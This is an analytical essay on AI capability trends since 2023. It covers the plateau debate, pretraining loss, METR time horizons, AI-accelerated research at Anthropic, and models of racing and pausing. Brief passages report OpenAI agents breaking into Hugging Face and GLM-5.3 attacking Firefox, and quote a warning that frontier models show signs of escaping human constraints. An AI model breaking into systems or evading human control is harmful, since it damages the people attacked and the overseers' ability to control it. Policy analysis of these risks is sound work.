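Claims that AI progress has plateaued are nearly as old as ChatGPT. Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* recalls that Bill Gates told a German newspaper in 2023 that scalable AI had "reached a plateau". The claim became big news in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within a week, Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling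 up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "there is no wall".

Figures that OpenAI published two years later suggest that Sutskever was right about his old company. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use this measure as a shared basis for safety standards.

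Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the results and reverses the sign:

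loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

If a model assigned probabilities of 50%, 80% and 90% to the correct tokens, its loss would be the average of 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, or 0.34. A perfect predictor would score 0.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The main exception was GPT-4.5, the larger model that OpenAI had called Orion. So the 2024 reports described a real problem.

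But abilities grew while the loss was nearly flat. The time horizon of OpenAI's best model rose about 60-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5. The gains came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before answering. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Kaplan describes the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index but hardly changed the loss.

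Shrinking returns to scale are also normal. Under the scaling laws that Kaplan and others published in 2020, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, and models improved under those laws for years. Showing that returns have shrunk faster than expected would require a plot of loss against training compute. OpenAI plotted loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against compute.

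### The loss started falling again in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls more in six months than it did in three years at the old rate. The ratio depends on how they fit the lines, and Techkoll reports a range of four to ten.

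Mowshowitz mentions three reasons to doubt the data. OpenAI admits the sample of code is small, the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

The cause of the break is also disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the fast decline in loss is partly catching up and should slow when the backlog runs out. That seems plausible, and Anthropic's data fit it. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and has fallen somewhat faster since, with a much less obvious break. The two companies measure loss on different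 data, so the levels aren't comparable. Still, if Anthropic was making steady progress, OpenAI's flat years look more like a problem at OpenAI than a limit on the method.

The sevenfold figure is as easy to misuse as the plateau was. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in METR's own capability index. They hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that improvements in this can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat. A politician who said that AI is now improving seven times faster would be making much the same mistake as one who said in 2025 that it had stopped improving, because both would be treating one part of a model's ability as the whole.

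### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Within two weeks, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?* that progress seemed to be slowing. New Scientist drew the same conclusion. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport (2025) compared pretraining to building a car and later training to souping it up. He thought companies had turned to later training because pretraining new models no longer brought much improvement.

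GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling because OpenAI had not scaled it up much. *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports Altman's remarks that the company was short of chips and had chosen a model that was cheap to run instead of another giant one.

The benchmark evidence was weak too. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that the New Scientist writer, when asked which tests showed a smaller leap, named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 a few points more. On HumanEval, a coding test, the scores were 0%, 67% and 93%. A score of 86% can rise by at most 14 points, so GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's 42-point gain on MMLU. On SWE-bench Verified, which had more room for improvement, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

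Obsolete also compares time horizons, using METR's estimates at the time:

| Step | Time horizon | Growth | Months between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 33-fold | 34 | 6.7 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes | 27-fold | 29 | 6.1 months |

Obsolete reads the smaller multiple as a possible relative slowdown. But GPT-5's step also took less time, and per month it was slightly faster.

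More models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between earlier generations. Users had already seen o1 and o3 by the time GPT-5 arrived, so they compared it with models a few months old. Their disappointment with the product launch gave officials very little evidence about the trend in capabilities.

### How far the claim travelled in Washington

Two days after the release, David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post. Sacks was disputing the idea of a rapid take-off, in which one model improves itself and leaves the rest behind. As evidence, he pointed out that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. Critics often describe the post as a claim that progress has plateaued, but that isn't quite accurate, because Sacks wrote that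 he did not mean to "gainsay the progress" and saw strong improvement in quality and price.

The leading companies' models perform similarly and keep overtaking one another, which is fair evidence that no company has pulled far ahead so far. It doesn't show how fast the models are improving, since five companies that all improve quickly will also produce this pattern. Sacks also called predictions of mass job loss as overhyped as AGI, but that doesn't follow either, because workers could lose their jobs to five similar models as easily as to one.

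Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong". Companies were also losing enthusiasm for the term. Goldman (2025) notes in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that Altman had been eager in January to say that AGI was close, but was calling the word unhelpful by August.

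The story spread beyond the White House. Mowshowitz quotes Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, as saying that many people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, as saying it made sense to focus on applications over abstract ideas like AGI, but at first left out his next sentence, which said that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper added it after he complained.

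It is much harder to show that the plateau story changed a policy. Obsolete notes that Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China followed shortly after Sacks's post. But Nvidia had announced in mid-July, three weeks before GPT-5 came out, that the government would grant the licences. Mowshowitz, who strongly opposed the chip sales, makes the same point about the administration's other choices, arguing that its officials had decided months earlier to compete for market share and that GPT-5 gave them a new talking point.

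The campaign to override state AI laws also began before GPT-5. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Later that month, Trump called for a single federal framework in his speech announcing the AI Action Plan, as Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy at the White House, recalls in an interview quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*. Trump's executive order against state laws that December cites the burden of complying with 50 sets of rules and competition with other countries. Neither reason depends on AI progress having stalled, though an official who thinks it has will more easily accept the absence of state laws.

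Six weeks after GPT-5's launch, Hammond used the model to make the opposite argument, telling House members that its time horizon was part of a rising trend. The strongest evidence that officials used the slowdown argument is in the advisers' own posts.

### Progress since the plateau claims

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. It also finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% from October 2024, a month before the first wave of stories about a plateau. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

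The time horizon of the best models has since passed the level where it stops growing in the OECD's stall scenario. The sceptics' best remaining evidence is companies' internal data, in which agents manage far shorter tasks than in METR's. But success rates are rising in those data too, so they are evidence that models are less capable than METR's data suggest, but not that progress has stalled.

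Growth may not keep speeding up, however. In a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist analyzes each company separately and finds that the growth rate of OpenAI's scores roughly doubled once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's rate was about constant before and after its change. If both changes came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, then Anthropic's recent acceleration repeats OpenAI's earlier one and is little evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Progress would still be about twice as fast as before 2024.

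### A careful forecast of slower growth

Sceptics can argue more convincingly that progress could slow than that it has already stalled. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) accept that time horizons have grown steadily and ask what happens if companies can't keep adding compute at the same rate.

They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and that methods improve through experiments, which use compute too. From this they derive:

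growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so fourfold annual growth is twice as fast as twofold. γ measures how much extra training compute raises the time horizon when methods stay the same, and r measures how much extra experimental compute improves methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. Time horizons would then grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute. They would double roughly every seven months, METR's original figure, if compute grew fourfold a year, and every 14 months if it grew twofold.

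Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% seven years later than without the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the relationship between compute and time horizon on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, with some levelling off at the top. If the levelling is real, week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, which is right given that they tested only two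 families.

Nobody can check the slowdown itself until 2028. But the 2026 data do put pressure on other parts of the model:

- **The starting rate.** Whitfill and colleagues projected from steady growth between 2019 and 2025. Agents reached week-long tasks in late 2026, over a year earlier than a seven-month doubling time implies, with no slowdown at all.
- **The link to compute.** A doubling every 3.6 months would require compute for research and training to grow about 14-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. Chips would have had to get more than three times cheaper every year to make up the difference.
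- **The source of better methods.** Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data saved 12-fold in compute and better model designs 3.7-fold. Their largest runs were some 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's, so the split at the frontier could be quite different, but it suggests that compute for experiments isn't the only thing that matters.

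Whitfill and colleagues also assume that there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods ever faster without more chips. They state this assumption and the limits it places on their model. Including human researchers in the model changes little, since halving compute growth would then cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could matter more, because a company can add them far faster than it can hire people. METR's finding that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic makes the no-singularity assumption the one most worth checking, though it would still hold under nostalgebraist's explanation of the same data.

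The timing of a slowdown matters most for policy. At the recent rate, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by early 2028. A slowdown that starts that year would barely delay that milestone, though it would delay later advances. The paper is therefore a good reason to doubt confident projections for the 2030s, but it does little to justify relaxing about the next two years.

### Danger does not require further progress

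Even if the plateau had been real, dangerous abilities would be far away only if no existing model had them. But by 2025 several companies could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eleven months after the launch of GPT-5. Neither case involved the runaway superintelligence that Sacks was arguing against.

If closed models stopped improving today, their abilities would still spread. Open-weight models would probably match them within three to seven months, based on recent estimates of the lag. People would also keep finding better ways to use existing models, such as by giving them more computing power per attempt.

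If progress stalled, regulators could write tests without expecting models to outgrow them within a year, and defenders would have time to catch up. A stall would also weaken the case for emergency powers over future systems. But rules about current misuse would stay useful longer, which is a reason to write them.

### What waiting costs

Waiting is sensible when rules written early are likely to be wrong and rules written later will still arrive in time. Compute thresholds suggest that early rules can be wrong. Governments chose their numbers in late 2023, just as OpenAI's pretraining loss went flat and progress moved to methods that compute totals capture badly. A legislator who took the plateau reports seriously in 2024 had a good argument for a different kind of trigger.

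Whether later rules arrive in time depends on how long they take to make. California needed about 15 months from the veto of SB 1047 to the day SB 53 took effect, and the EU needed about 20 months from choosing its threshold to applying the duties. If legislators had started a law in August 2025 and kept to California's timetable, it would have taken effect in November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in. To wait safely, an official would need to be confident that danger was at least two years off, and one disappointing product could not justify that confidence.

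Some people who think AGI is distant still think regulation can't wait. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022 and criticized GPT-5 in the New York Times, has long campaigned for stronger regulation. He estimates that AGI is roughly 8 to 15 years away, which is not long for a government that has to build an agency.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against drastic rules, and it doesn't depend on progress having stalled. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, even if its methods improve quickly. Factories took a generation to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and hospitals to be slow to hand decisions to AI for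 similar reasons, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining powerful models to a few trusted companies, which they think would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. But they don't recommend waiting. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, and to reduce uncertainty by funding research on risks, collecting incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. These policies would make sense whether or not METR's trend continues, and they resemble parts of SB 53.

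Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest on jobs, where employers control the pace of adoption. It is weaker on cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't need a hospital to adopt AI in order to attack it. They would answer that defenders can use the same tools, and that the best place to stop an attack is often the target's own systems. That is partly true, but defenders, unlike attackers, depend on slow institutions, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox worked because the fixes had not yet reached users.

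## The same trends as a case for racing and for restraint

People who agree that AI is improving fast still disagree about whether to speed it up or slow it down. Suppose one country's AI is six months ahead of another's. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, the leader's AI can do tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower's. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the leader's AI can do tasks 3.2 times as long. A steeper trend makes a lead more valuable, but it also makes haste more dangerous by leaving less time to test each generation of models before a stronger one arrives. Choosing between racing and restraint also depends on assumptions about rivals, security and safety research, which capability charts don't measure.

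### Racing

The best-known argument for racing that starts from a trend is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Its main chart shows effective compute, or training compute multiplied by the efficiency of training methods. Aschenbrenner estimated that each factor was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. Beside the trend line, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and he extended the line to an automated AI researcher around 2027. He wrote that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

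The trend line for effective compute has held up fairly well. Tenfold annual growth would give a 1,000-fold increase over three years. The largest known training run used about 25 times GPT-4's compute, and training methods have probably become about 27 times more efficient since late 2023, for a combined increase of nearly 700-fold. The comparisons with schoolchildren were Aschenbrenner's judgment, and nobody has measured how much effective compute it takes to replace a researcher.

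Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States must build superintelligence before China, protect its laboratories from theft and eventually run the effort as a government project. He also wanted a lead for safety, because the US could slow down at the most dangerous point if it were a year or two ahead rather than only a month or two.

Official documents adopted the idea of an AI race but mostly did not cite the trend measurements. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cited no growth rate when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It asked for long-term contracts for AI and data centre companies and the highest priority in defence procurement.

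The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a different race, to build the largest AI ecosystem. It argues that the country that does so will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits, so it calls for less regulation, more data centres and more exports of American AI. A country could win that race without being first to any particular ability. The plan relies most directly on the trend in electricity, contrasting stagnant American capacity with China's rapidly growing grid.

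The full argument needs six premises:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| AI is improving quickly | Measured |
| It will keep improving until it can do AI research or change the military balance | Extrapolated |
| China is close behind | Measured, at several months |
| Moving faster gives the US a lead that lasts | Not measured |
| That lead makes the US safer | Not measured |
| Safety work keeps up with the faster pace | Not measured |

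The premise that a lead lasts looks weak because Chinese open-weight models follow the frontier so closely. Faster American progress would extend the lead only if companies made advances faster than those advances leaked abroad.

A lead in AI capabilities can improve security, as Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to defenders suggests. But Anthropic had to be willing to hold the model back from general release, and a race discourages companies from doing that.

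When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, Amodei said the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. This is telling evidence about the state of safety work because the company has reason to sound confident.

### Restraint

People who want to slow down rely most on a measurement from the same month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

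The public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain than that interval suggests and would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

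METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain it. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, so Anthropic may have been partly catching up on reinforcement learning. Readers can't weigh these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

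AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary leaves out the range and the fact that the finding covers only well-specified tasks, where AI improves fastest.

Cotra, who had no part in METR's assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that doubling the rate of AI progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Models improve through both more compute and better methods. She calculates that if the two had contributed equally and compute growth stayed the same, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If improving methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, that tripling would take nine times as much labour.

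With other plausible inputs she gets four to nine, and she raises it to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. This is close to the 12-fold speed-up Anthropic's staff informally report, but METR's 2025 trial with developers showed that such reports are weak evidence. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives a labour speed-up of only about three.

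In a November 10 securities filing, Anthropic stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold applies when the company observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models. It didn't identify those models in the filing or say how much faster it expects progress to become.

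An observed speed-up might have triggered the threshold months earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed it. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, just short of 2. But most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

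Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its policy calls for closer recording of AI development work, stronger security and more alignment testing. The policy lists more demanding steps as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless AI accelerates its own research. On that reading, Anthropic has used the same trend both to argue for caution and to plan its business.

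### What the six-week delay bought

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies need to slow down during what he considers the most treacherous stretch of AI development. But he calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to improve its successors.

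He also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favours a much longer pause, modelled the effect on dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates:

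| Measure | AI matches top human AI researchers | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Most of Anthropic's progress continues during the delay because its other research does. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because the delay may set Anthropic back six weeks against its competitors while postponing the danger by only a few days. The estimate also leaves out any progress Anthropic's researchers make on security and alignment in the meantime, which was the purpose of the delay.

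The argument for restraint has its own gaps:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| AI is speeding up AI development | Measured at one company, with most of the evidence redacted |
| The speed-up will continue | Extrapolated |
| Safety researchers would use the extra time well | Not measured |
| Rivals would slow down too | Not measured |
| Each side can check that the others comply | Not measured |

OpenAI has proposed that companies pace development by pretraining loss, so at least one rival has shown interest in slowing down. But a proposal is only weak evidence of what a company will do when slowing down would lose it customers. Lifland doubts that action within the US is enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter. He wants the US to pause AI research now and seek an agreement with China. If China insists on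 racing, he wants the US to resume research as slowly as it can without losing the race.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests how hard checking would be. Even though the company invited METR in, the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and left both organisations uncertain about what the data meant. Government inspectors would face one less obstacle because they wouldn't need to publish their evidence, but the companies or countries they inspected might want to mislead them. Counting chips is easier than judging progress, though Kaplan's disclosure suggests that frontier models can come from smaller training runs than outsiders expect.

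### A model of competing companies

Two papers from November 2026 by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, express the unmeasured premises as equations. Both model a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, in line with Kumar and Manning's forecast of about fourfold growth a year. At full speed, a company spends half of its compute on capabilities research and 5% on safety, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

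The risk of catastrophe in any month is:

risk = (risk of having the model + risk of advancing × speed of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts the risk at every later level to 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore lets companies reach each level with more knowledge, but they also spend more months exposed to risk from the AI models they already have. At full speed, the total probability of catastrophe is 75%. That figure and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the results aren't independent evidence for its views.

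The first paper, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models three companies choosing how much compute to spend on research. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all three. If the companies race, they finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1%.

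The common rule is far stricter than the word "pacing" suggests. Under the paper's formula for arrival dates, stretching the takeoff to 69 months requires cutting research's share of compute from 50% to less than 0.1%. Progress continues at that share only because total compute keeps doubling.

The contest for the prize drives most of the result. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative risk by 0.083. A company that cared only about getting its payoff sooner and its own third of the added danger would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0075. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that companies choose to spend half their compute on research, so the contest has to account for the difference. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%.

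The model also suggests that auditing safety isn't enough. Forcing every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, because the companies still race. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties, so in the model it doesn't slow anyone down. Restraint by a single company doesn't achieve much either, since its rivals slow down only partially.

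### A model of two countries

The second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), examines how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause. Each would benefit from a mutual pause but could gain more by secretly continuing. An agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The amount of monitoring needed depends on the response window, the time a country has to act after the other starts to cheat.

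Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a follower that broke the agreement could catch up in 5.74 months. The necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9.

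| Change to the example | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |

The AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the US and China includes a five-year pause, longer than any of these. Gan treats such a pause as possible only with cheaper monitoring, faster responses or verified safety work. The dates deserve little weight because they rest on illustrative payoffs and an assumed 12-month window for the leader, but the reasoning behind them is more robust. A training pause that doesn't limit chip production gets harder to enforce every month, so negotiators would have good reason to limit compute growth too.

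The paper also gives advocates of racing a serious argument against slowing down alone. If the follower keeps racing, some domestic rules that reduce the leader's own risk raise global risk, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up and its models are very powerful.

Compute growth is the only trend in this debate that is a direct input to the models. Whether an agreement holds depends much more on the cost of monitoring, which nobody has measured. A pilot inspection of a few data centres would probably provide more evidence on whether a pause could work than another year of time-horizon data.

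### How officials have used the trends

There seems to be no published count of how often officials use AI progress to argue for racing or for restraint. Among prominent federal documents since late 2024, more argue for racing. The Commission's Manhattan Project proposal and the Action Plan both rest on competition with China and rely little on capability trends. The House chairmen who reported on Chinese open-weight models wanted an American alternative. The trend figures came mostly from witnesses and research groups.

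US policy moved somewhat towards caution in autumn 2026. Besides the accord, the White House took steps to set up an incident hotline with China. These measures add oversight and communication but do not limit the speed of development.

In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

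The essay is good evidence that the Party allows such warnings at a high level, but weak evidence that China would slow down, because a government can sincerely fear a technology and still want to lead in it. China's 2017 national AI plan called for laws and ethical rules while aiming to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. An offer from China to let inspectors into its data centres would be much stronger evidence of its willingness to pause than another essay.
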